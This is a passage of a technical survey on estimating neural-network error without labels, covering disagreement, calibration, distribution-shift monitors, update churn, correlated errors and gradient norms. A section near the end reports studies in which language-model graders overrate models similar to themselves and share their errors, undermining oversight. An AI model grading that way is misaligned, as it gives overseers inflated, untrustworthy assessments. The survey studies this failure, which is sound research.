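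The *class-aggregated calibration error* (CACE) sums the absolute deviations from this condition, weighting each by how often that share of votes occurs. The gap between expected error and expected disagreement cannot exceed CACE, but it can be much smaller. For the CIFAR-10 runs with different starting weights, CACE was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030.

### Why a single pair can be enough

The proof concerns averages over many runs, so it does not explain why one pair already comes close. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, offers a likely reason. Jordan trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Most of this variation came from using a limited set of test images, since the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of new images was only 0.03 points.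 Errors on different images were nearly independent, so chance differences largely cancel over thousands of images.

The same work gives indirect support for calibration. With two classes and independent errors, the variance of the test error between runs is $D/2n$, where $D$ is the expected disagreement and $n$ is the number of test inputs. If disagreement equals the error $e$, the variance should be $e/2n$. Jordan divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in 511 ways, and $e/2n$ predicted the variation between runs almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$).

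Some training is less stable than this. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The estimated standard deviation between runs on new data was 0.2 points for the smaller version and 2.1 points for the larger one, so a single pair of the larger networks could give a misleading estimate of error.

Techniques that make runs more alike can also worsen calibration. One is *test-time augmentation*, which averages a network's predictions over several altered copies of an image. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reports that it reduces the variation between runs but worsens calibration. Disagreement would then probably understate the error.

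### The objection that checking calibration takes labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the method is circular. To know that disagreement is close to error on a new data set, a tester must know that the ensemble is calibrated there. Measuring calibration requires correct labels, and a tester with enough labels can calculate the error directly.

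They also give a much shorter proof of the equality. The expected disagreement rate is the error the ensemble would have if each label were correct as often as its votes predict, and calibration means that it is. The equality doesn't require separate training. If one network's probabilities are calibrated, two labels drawn at random from them will disagree as often as one such label is wrong. But single networks are usually overconfident. Ensembles tend to be better calibrated, though the improvement can be small. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of networks that outline brain tumours, combining three runs lowered the calibration error by about 0.01.

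For their main experiment, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which also contains shrunken photographs from another collection. They began with the images the networks disagreed on least and gradually added the rest. As they added images, three measures of calibration error, including CACE, rose, and all three were higher on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern for ensembles tested on large photographs and on drawings and paintings. Calibration is therefore worst where disagreement is high, which is where a tester most needs a reliable estimate.

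Yet the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The experiment supports the original observation but casts doubt on CACE as an explanation for it. One possible reason is that CACE counts all deviations as positive, whereas deviations in opposite directions cancel out in the gap.

Jiang and colleagues accepted the point about labels and, according to Kirsch and Gal, added a caveat about it to the final version of their paper. They still consider it reasonable to assume calibration when the test data resemble the training data. Evidence from image classifiers mostly supports this, but a tester cannot treat the equality between disagreement and test error as guaranteed, because it rests on observation.

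Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, call calibration a strong assumption and try to replace it with one about features. In their model, an image contains either a few common features or many rare ones, and a network is more likely to learn a feature that occurs often. A network classifies an image correctly if it has learned any of the image's features. Otherwise it guesses, and networks with features in common tend to make the same guess. In simulations, agreement followed accuracy closely when the numbers of common and rare features kept a fixed ratio, but not when the researchers changed only the number of rare ones.

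As the model predicted, merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two, three or five left the gap between error and disagreement at 4 to 5 points. The researchers then divided the photographs into five equal groups by how blue they were. The gap was 5 points in two groups and between 7 and 10 in the others. In the group with the largest gap, networks were wrong on 41% of images and disagreed on 31%. The researchers report that this was the least blue group, but their table shows it was the middle one, so their explanation is less convincing than the result. The equality between error and disagreement can weaken on natural photographs even without any difference between training and test data.

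It is also unclear which kind of variation between runs gives the best calibration. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues found lower calibration errors when runs differed in their training data. For medical images, *Lost in the Folds* (2026) found that ensembles were better calibrated when their members differed only in random seed than when the members were trained on different parts of the data.

### Guarantees without calibration

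Disagreement can also give an upper limit on error without any assumption about calibration. A network $f$ can be wrong only where a second network $g$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so

$$\text{error}(f) \leq \text{error}(g) + \mathrm{Dis}(f,g)$$

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) limits the error of a network $f$ by comparing it with a *surrogate* $g$, a model for which existing theory gives a limit on the error. If $g$ is wrong on at most 8% of inputs and disagrees with $f$ on 3%, then $f$ is wrong on at most 11%, plus a margin for the limited sample. Measuring the disagreement needs no labels. The paper reports tight limits for digits, CIFAR-10 and product reviews, but says that a good surrogate may be hard to find for a very complex network. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) uses networks trained without part of the labelled data as surrogates. In both cases, the limit for $f$ can never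 be lower than the limit for the surrogate, even if $f$ is much more accurate.

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, ask when independent training will produce models that agree. They study models that predict a number and define disagreement $D$ as the average squared difference between two predictions. If $\bar f$ is the average of $f_1$ and $f_2$, and MSE is the mean squared error, then

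$$D(f_1,f_2) = 2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_1) + \mathrm{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f)\big)$$

Suppose the right answer is 0 and the models predict 3 and 1. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, and the squared error of their average prediction is 4. The formula gives $2(9+1-8) = 4$, which is the squared difference between 3 and 1. Two models therefore disagree strongly only if averaging their predictions would bring the squared error well below the mean of their separate squared errors.

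A network with $2n$ neurons can compute the average of two networks with $n$ neurons each. If $R_n$ is the lowest error that any network with $n$ neurons can reach, and both networks come within $\varepsilon$ of it, then

$$D(f_1,f_2) \leq 4\,(R_n - R_{2n} + \varepsilon)$$

If the lowest error is 0.30 with $n$ neurons and 0.29 with $2n$, and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, disagreement is at most 0.04. The networks must nearly agree because doubling their size would barely reduce the error, even though the error is still large. The theorem assumes that training produces a network whose error is close to the lowest possible for its size, which is hard to check.

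This concerns squared differences between numbers, so it does not contradict the results for classifiers, but it shows that networks can agree and still be inaccurate. Classifiers can do this too. If 70% of similar inputs have the label A and 30% have the label B, and every network predicts A, the error is 30% and the disagreement is zero. The networks in the 2021 experiments were trained to fit nearly every training label, including any noisy ones, which may be one reason their predictions varied enough for disagreement to match error.

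### What an average cannot show about single failures

Even a perfect estimate of the error rate does not show which inputs a network gets wrong. Suppose two networks choose between two classes, each is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and they disagree on 100. Exactly one network is wrong on each input where they disagree, which accounts for 100 of the 200 errors. The other 100 errors come from 50 inputs on which both networks are wrong. A tester who checks only the disagreements will miss half the errors. With more classes the proportion can differ, because both networks may be wrong when they disagree.

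The disagreement rate also doesn't show which network to trust on a particular input. In Jordan's experiment, 36% of the runs classified one image correctly and 61% classified another correctly, and runs that got one right were hardly more or less likely to get the other right. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) adds that the rate counts a difference only when the networks predict different labels. If one network gives a label a probability of 51% and another gives it 99%, they count as agreeing, although the first is much closer to predicting a different label.

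Networks with similar error rates can also differ in robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often it could be proved that no small change to an input would change the network's prediction. For digit classifiers trained with different random seeds, the results on two test sets had a correlation of at least 0.97, so some runs were consistently more robust than others. For classifiers of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

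Using more than two models does not eliminate errors on which they agree. In *SynthAVE* (2026), language models check automatically generated labels for online products. Counting only the errors in disputed labels gave an accuracy of 92.6%. Experts then checked samples of the labels the models had accepted and found no errors in 100 unanimous cases but 12 in 300 cases with mixed votes, which lowered the estimated accuracy to 90.5%. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) compares several lines of reasoning from the same language model. Error rates were typically 40% to 70% when agreement was low and generally below 15% when it was unanimous, so many unanimous answers could still be wrong.

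To find individual failures, a tester needs a score for each answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) feed one language model's answer to a second and measure either how improbable the text is under the second model or how uncertain that model is while processing it. On questions about academic subjects, trivia and school mathematics, both scores identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. Neither score is likely to catch a mistake that the second model would also make with confidence.

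## Disagreement after new data or a model update, and errors that versions share

The disagreement rate of two networks is close to their error rate on data that resemble the training data. Data in use often differ from the training data (a distribution shift), as when images come from a hospital with different equipment, and the two rates can then diverge. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used disagreement directly as an estimate of error on shifted data, and the estimate was off by an average of 2.6 to 9.0 percentage points, depending on the data. Several later methods instead compare disagreement on the new data with disagreement on familiar data.

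### Predicting accuracy from a line of agreements

Miller and colleagues had found that the accuracy of many classifiers on shifted data follows a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on familiar data. Drawing that line takes labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rates of pairs of networks often follow almost the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. Their method, ALine, works as follows:

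1. Measure how often each pair in a collection of networks agrees on familiar data and on new data.
2. Fit a straight line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$ to these pairs of rates.
3. Put each network's accuracy on labelled familiar data into the same line to predict its accuracy on the new data:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, which makes the points fit a straight line better.

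For CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs collected to imitate CIFAR-10, the agreement line had $a = 0.857$ and $b = -0.205$. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, this line predicts 88.6% accuracy on the new photographs. The line fitted to actual accuracies gives 87.9%, so the prediction is about 0.7 points too high.

The table shows how well straight lines fitted accuracy and agreement. It then gives the average error, in percentage points, of a refined version called ALine-D and of disagreement used directly.

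| New data | $R^2$, accuracy / agreement | ALine-D | Disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 / 0.997 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another imitation | 0.999 / 0.996 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2, large photographs | 0.997 / 0.993 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 / 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Tissue from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.263 / 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.738 / 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

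ALine fails on the tissue and wildlife images, but a tester can anticipate this without labels because the agreement rates do not form a line either. ALine can also be wrong when agreement does form a line. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line was almost perfect, so a tester without labels would have had no warning. But its slope was 0.839, while the accuracy line's was 0.768. For a network with 95% accuracy on familiar data, this difference makes the prediction 4 points too high.

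The matching slopes also seem to occur only in neural networks. With random forests and other classical methods, agreement sometimes formed a line, but not the same one as accuracy. Getting enough networks need not take much extra training, since versions saved during a single training run gave accuracy predictions that were, on average, within 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

### Training a critic to find the worst case

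An estimate that is good on average can still be far too optimistic for one particular shift. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore look for an upper limit on the error. They train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the network on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. The *disagreement discrepancy* between network $h$ and critic $h'$ is

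$$\Delta(h,h') = \mathrm{Dis}_{\text{new}}(h,h') - \mathrm{Dis}_{\text{familiar}}(h,h')$$

If the critic always gave the right answer, this would be exactly the rise in the network's error. The method assumes that the trained critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that rise. With $n_S$ familiar and $n_T$ new inputs, the following limit then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h) \leq \text{error}_{\text{familiar}}(h) + \Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

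Suppose the network is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of familiar inputs and 20% of new ones. The limit is then $5 + (20 - 2) = 23\%$ plus the last term, a margin that allows for the limited number of samples. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the margin is 3.4 points. With 68 new images, the smallest set in the experiments, it is at least 18 points.

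Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from the margin, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the assumption is justified. They argue that training makes the critic as unfavourable to the network as possible, whereas nobody chose the right answers for that purpose. The critic is only a linear layer on top of the network's features or class scores, but earlier work suggests that such a layer can classify shifted data well.

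Their experiments covered 11 image collections. In each cell of the table, the first number is for ordinary networks and the second is for *domain-adversarial* ones, whose training makes the features of familiar and new data hard to tell apart.

| Method | Average gap from true error, points | Cases in which true error did not exceed the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 / 19.2 | 100% / 100% |
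| Critic on class scores | 15.0 / 9.4 | 98.9% / 75.0% |
| Critic on class scores, no margin | 8.3 / 6.4 | 75.6% / 41.7% |
| Estimate from the network's confidence | 6.7 / 8.4 | 30.0% / 18.3% |

The limit that always held was 28 points too high on average for ordinary networks. Coverage was lower for domain-adversarial networks because of how the method works. If familiar and new inputs have nearly the same features, a critic that uses those features can hardly agree with the network on the familiar inputs and disagree on the new ones, even if the network's error has risen.

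The limit also depends on finding a critic that disagrees enough. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, the loss Rosenfeld and Garg used to train the critic can lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data. That loss compares the score of the network's predicted class with the average of the other scores, but the critic predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose the network predicts class 1. A critic with scores of 2, 3 and 0 for the three classes disagrees and has a loss of 0.97 (using natural logarithms), while one with scores of 2, 1.9 and 1.9 agrees but has a lower loss of 0.74.

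Marchant and colleagues replace this loss with $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the critic's probability for the network's predicted class. This gives 0.30 and 0.44, which are in the right order. Across 130 combinations of shift and network, their loss gave the larger discrepancy almost 80% of the time. But with either loss, the true error exceeded the limit more often than the guarantee allows when $\delta$ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but they checked only networks trained without domain-adversarial training, while the replication included networks trained with and without it.

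### An alarm for a network in use

A hospital may not need to know the exact error rate if it can tell that a network has got worse. Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, raises an alarm when disagreement is unusually high. Most of the work takes place before deployment:

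1. Train the network with a last layer that gives a mean and a spread for each class score instead of a single number.
2. Draw a batch of, say, 50 inputs from familiar data not used in training. For each input, draw random class scores, convert them to probabilities and draw a label from these. Doing this 5,000 times gives 5,000 alternative sets of labels for the batch.
3. Calculate how often each set differs from the network's own predictions, and record the highest of the 5,000 disagreement rates.
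4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 batches to learn which maximum rates are normal.
5. In use, collect a batch of unlabelled inputs of the same size and calculate its maximum rate in the same way. Raise the alarm if it reaches the level that only the top 10% of familiar batches reached.

For example, if 900 of the familiar batches stayed below 34%, a new batch with a maximum of 40% triggers the alarm. The device running the monitor doesn't need labels or the training data.

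The alternative labels stand in for other networks that would fit the training data equally well. But D3M draws these labels from the network's own probabilities, so it can miss errors that the network makes with confidence, as a ranking by uncertainty can.

The 10% threshold should produce false alarms on about 10% of familiar batches. Some training runs exceeded that rate, and Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure until they had ten runs below it. The table gives the average detection rate of those ten runs on data where the network was known to perform worse. Detectron, the strongest competing method overall, trains new classifiers on each batch and needs the training data.

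| New data | D3M, 10 / 20 / 50 / 200 inputs | Detectron, 10 / 20 / 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% / 25% / 69% / 99% | 24% / 57% / 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% / 45% / 74% / 99% | 37% / 54% / 83% |
| Tissue from another hospital | 89% / 93% / 99% / 100% | 97% / 100% / 96% |

With 200 inputs, D3M almost never missed the deterioration. Small batches gave erratic results; with 50 inputs, the standard deviation between runs was 33 points for heart patients. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly by how well they detected these shifts. A hospital cannot tune the monitor to a shift it has not yet seen, although it can discard runs with too many false alarms.

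D3M did well on the tissue images, where ALine's predictions were 5.5 points off. An alarm only needs disagreement to rise when the network gets worse, but an estimate also needs the rise to be the right size.

A useful monitor also should not raise alarms when the data change without hurting performance. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M for this on hospital records of more than 200,000 patients, with a network that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the network on data from before 2018 and checked it on each half-year that followed. According to their project page, its performance hardly dropped and D3M raised few alarms, while several methods that only measure whether the data have changed raised many. When they trained the network on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, performance fell, and D3M detected the drop more often as the share of older patients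 grew.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. If a bank changes its definition of fraud, the network's error can rise while the inputs, and therefore the disagreement, do not change. Detection also fails if the alternative labels already disagree as much on familiar data as on the new data. Nguyen and colleagues show that the chance of an alarm then cannot rise much above the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the tester collects. A more accurate network makes this less likely.

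### What an update repairs and what it breaks

Disagreement also arises when the data stay the same but the developer replaces the network. *Predictive churn* is the share of predictions that change between the old and new versions. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) points out that some changes are welcome because they correct old errors, and others are harmless because they replace one wrong answer with another. The damaging changes are *negative flips*, in which the new version gets an input wrong that the old one got right.

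Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 inputs from 90% to 92%:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The update repaired 50 predictions and broke 30, for a net gain of 20. Those 80 changes make churn at least 8%, and it could be up to 13% if the versions also give different answers on the 50 inputs that both get wrong. An update could produce the same two accuracies while breaking anywhere from 0 to 80 predictions.

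*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), on image classifiers, defines the *negative flip rate* as the share of all inputs that are negative flips, or 3% in this example. Other work divides by the 900 inputs that the old version got right, which gives 3.3%. Because the rate over all inputs cannot exceed the new version's error rate, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also reports the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips, here 30 of 80, or 37.5%.

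Without labels, a tester can see only that the versions disagree on between 80 and 130 inputs. These inputs include every repaired and every broken prediction, so labelling them is enough to find out which version is more accurate on the whole set. The versions agree on the other 870 or more inputs, so labelling those would not change the comparison.

Some churn would occur even without any improvement. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) relates it to the many possible models that fit the data almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. An update replaces one of these models with another, so some predictions change. Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces this variation but multiplies the computation needed to run the model. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) explores this technique for text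 classifiers.

Negative flips are also common in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates that reached more than 60% in updates such as the one from Llama 1 to Llama 2, with more flips where the overall improvement was smaller. The highest rates need careful reading because even a slightly lower score can count as a flip for summaries, which makes the count far more sensitive than one based on right and wrong answers.

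Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points in the five updates within one model generation or to the next comparable one. Yet new versions failed some questions that the old ones had answered correctly. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one programming benchmark, every update broke at least 8% of the old version's correct solutions (at least 10 out of at most 125). On a second programming benchmark, the minimum was about 6%.

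Sheng and Lu also tested whether a tester could predict the flips. Larger changes in the model's probabilities made an answer more likely to break only on some tasks. On multiple-choice questions, the new version's low confidence was the best predictor. If the tester knew that the old version was right, this measure rated a random flip as riskier than a random unbroken answer 82% to 85% of the time on the main benchmark. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, probably because the new version is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong.

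Measures of the difference between the two versions' probabilities added information more often for programming and harder mathematics. In one update of Google's Gemma model, sending the riskiest 10% of programming problems back to the old version recovered 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Two other cases showed no clear gain, because going back to the old version also loses the new version's repairs.

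The negative flip rate is useful for other changes too. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies it to a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions. A flip here is a question the model answered correctly before it learned to abstain but no longer does.

### Mistakes that versions have in common

Like separately trained networks, an old and a new version can share mistakes that comparing them will not reveal. In the update example, both versions are wrong on 50 of the 1,000 inputs. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only $0.10 \times 0.08 \times 1{,}000 = 8$ inputs.

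*Error consistency*, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, corrects for this chance overlap. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models of the same accuracies, then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For the update, $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.92$ and $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.90 \times 0.92 + 0.10 \times 0.08 = 0.836$, so $\kappa = 0.51$. Most of the 92% raw overlap comes from high accuracy, so it overstates how similar the two versions are.

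This measure treats two different wrong answers as agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. For 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions from the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. A tester comparing two typical models on the Helm questions would therefore see no disagreement on about 60% of the questions that both get wrong.

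Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. On the Hugging Face data, agreement on errors was about 7 points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture, after adjusting for other characteristics. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. DeepXplore's assumption that independently built networks rarely share errors is therefore poor for language models.

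More accurate models also shared more of their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, which they divided into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as $\kappa$ but uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer:

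$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities for option $o$. The expected agreement is that of two independent models that give the right answer the same average probabilities as the real ones and divide the rest evenly among the wrong answers. CAPA is 0 for models that agree only this much and 1 for models that always give the same answer with certainty.

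CAPA also rises with confidence. Two identical models score 0 if they both give each of two options a probability of 50%. If capable models are more confident, that alone could produce part of the trend. But Goel and colleagues found consistent trends using other measures, so confidence is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

Both studies compare models' agreement with what chance would produce, but some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing else in common would agree more often than random choices do. Errors in the answer key could also exaggerate how much agreement rises with accuracy. Good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of their errors because they make fewer real ones.

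Shared errors also distort the results when one language model grades another. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a grading model overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 others without an answer key. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that every grader still gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. One version of Qwen2.5 marked 71% of a smaller version's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice form of the questions the smaller Qwen2.5 scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

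## Gradient norms, sharpness and weight norms as predictors of generalisation

Measuring disagreement takes at least two networks, but other indicators can be computed from the gradients, weights or features of a single network, and many need only the training data. If one of them closely followed performance on new data, a developer could choose between trained networks without labelling any new examples. Most studies test these indicators against the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a network's loss or error on new data and on its training data.

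### Small gradients and memorised labels

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared derivatives. Training moves the weights until the loss hardly falls any more, so a small gradient on the training data mainly shows that training has almost finished. (Gradients that explode or vanish along the way can reveal a broken training run, which is a separate use.)

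A network can reach a training gradient close to zero without learning anything useful. Suppose a developer gives each training image a random label from ten classes and trains a large network until it assigns each image's label a probability of 99.9%. The loss and the gradient are then close to zero, but the network has only memorised the labels and will do no better than guessing on new images. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, cite work from 2016 showing that networks can fit random labels and yet generalise on natural data; the training gradient is small in both cases.

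A small gradient doesn't even guarantee a small training loss. Suppose two images have identical features but different labels, A and B, and the network gives each label a probability of 50%. The two images push the weights equally hard in opposite directions, so the average gradient is zero even though the network is only guessing.

### What the last layer's gradient contains

The last layer of a classifier turns an image's features $z_j$ into a score $s_k = \sum_j W_{kj} z_j$ for each class $k$, and the scores into probabilities $p_k = e^{s_k}/\sum_c e^{s_c}$. The usual loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the right class. This equals $-s_y + \ln \sum_c e^{s_c}$. If $s_k$ rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate $p_k$, and the first falls at the rate 1 if $k$ is the right class. The derivative of the loss is therefore $p_k - 1$ for the right class and $p_k$ for every other class. Since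 $s_k$ depends on the weight $W_{kj}$ through the feature $z_j$, the derivative for that weight is this difference multiplied by $z_j$. For a batch of $B$ images, the whole gradient is

$$\nabla_W L = \frac{1}{B}\,(P - Y)\,Z^{\mathsf T}$$

where $P$ contains the predicted probabilities, $Y$ has a 1 for each right class and 0 elsewhere, and $Z$ contains the features.

The factor $P - Y$ is the list of prediction errors, so this gradient cannot be computed without labels. Take an image with the features (2, 1) and predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.36 and the gradient norm is 0.84. If the second class is correct, the loss is 1.61 and the norm is 2.39. For a single image, the norm is high largely because the network is wrong. In a batch, gradients from different images can cancel, so the norm is related to the loss but is not just another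 measure of it.

In *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, Wu and Summa (2026) propose using this norm to choose among saved versions of a network without a validation set (labelled data set aside for such choices). They compute the gradient on a labelled batch of training data and choose the version with the smallest norm. Across 25 ImageNet classifiers, they report a correlation of −0.845 between the norm and accuracy on validation images.

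The figure of −0.845 is probably an average of 25 correlations, one per training run, rather than a measure of how well the norm ranks 25 different models. The paper's method section describes correlating the two quantities over the course of a training run, and −0.845 lies between the values for convolutional networks (−0.825) and transformers (−0.876), as such an average would. One of the paper's tables labels the figure as a comparison across architectures, but Wu and Summa also write that ranking models from different families remains unreliable. If the figure is an average over runs, it shows that the gradient norm shrinks as accuracy rises during training, as the training loss usually does too.

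Wu and Summa used the norm to pick a version of each of seven networks from the last part of training. With the same settings for all seven, the chosen version was on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best one available. Adjusting the settings for each network reduced the gap to 1.1 points, which they treat as an optimistic limit.

Their strongest correlation, a rank correlation of −0.979 between gradient norm and quality, comes from 12 models that outline objects in photographs. The gradients and the quality scores came from the same 500 labelled validation images, so both reflect errors on the same pictures. A tester with those labels could calculate the quality score directly, so this experiment gives no evidence that the norm can replace validation data.

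Wu and Summa call all their experiments illustrative and leave rigorous tests to a later paper. They justify using the gradient norm by its relation to sharpness. Near a minimum of the loss, they approximate the norm as the largest curvature multiplied by the distance to the minimum. A small norm can therefore mean that the surrounding region is flat, or only that the weights are very close to a sharp minimum.

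The gradient norm also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling all the features and halving the last layer's weights leaves every prediction the same but doubles the norm. Wu and Summa tried dividing the norm by the size of the features, which removes this effect, and by the size of the weights, which makes the result four times as large instead of twice. They nevertheless found the version divided by the weights more stable within families of older convolutional networks, and its correlation with accuracy among five sizes of ResNet was −0.965.

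The relation seems to reverse for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Wu and Summa associate larger gradients with better images, although they also say that low points of the gradient score coincide with improvements. A developer could not apply a rule for classifiers to these models.

### Gradients without labels

A tester who computes a gradient on unlabelled data must substitute something for the correct labels, and what a large gradient means depends on that substitute.

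Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, replace the right answer with equal probabilities for all $C$ classes. Their score, GradNorm, adds up the absolute values of the last layer's gradient for a single input. From the formula above, it splits into two factors:

$$S(x) = \Big(\sum_j |z_j|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \big|p_k - \tfrac{1}{C}\big|\Big)$$

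The first is the total size of the features, and the second is how far the prediction is from equal probabilities for every class. With features that add up to 3, the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) give a score of 3.4, and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) give 0.4. A high score suggests that the input resembles the training data.

If the tester instead uses the predicted class as the label, the direction reverses and familiar inputs have small gradients, because the network already gives that class a high probability. Huang and colleagues found that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images also overlapped much more with this label.

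One test of GradNorm used a network trained on ImageNet and photographs of organisms, scenes, places and textures that belong to none of the network's classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, GradNorm wrongly accepted an average of 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones. The best competing method, based on the raw class scores, accepted 71.0%, and the highest predicted probability accepted 77.0%. GradNorm worked best with gradients from the last layer, and using all layers raised the share wrongly accepted to 69.4%.

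The advantage did not hold up well in a later comparison. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) measured how often a score ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 50%. The unfamiliar images were either close to the training data, such as small photographs of other objects, or far from it, such as textures.

| Training data | GradNorm, close / far | Highest probability, close / far |
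|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9% / 57.6% | 88.0% / 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% / 69.1% | 80.3% / 77.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 72.8% / 84.3% | 83.3% / 90.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 73.0% / 90.3% | 76.0% / 85.2% |

GradNorm beat the simplest baseline in only one of the eight cases. That case used images far from the thousand ImageNet classes, which is close to the setting its inventors had tested it in. On CIFAR-10 it was little better than guessing. Gradients may still be useful in another form, since *GROOD* (2023), a later paper on a gradient-based method, reports better results than existing methods on the same benchmark.

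Gradients can also serve to estimate accuracy on a whole set of unlabelled data. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, do this in four steps:

1. Run the network on all the new inputs.
2. If its highest probability for an input exceeds a threshold, use the predicted class as the label. Otherwise, draw a label at random.
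3. Compute the last layer's gradient from these invented labels.
4. Take its norm. A larger norm suggests lower accuracy.

The random labels prevent the method from treating every prediction as correct. Xie and colleagues report a strong linear relation between the norm and accuracy, and better results than eight other methods on 11 benchmarks with shifted data. To estimate accuracy from the norm, a tester would need to fit the line on a few data sets with known accuracies.

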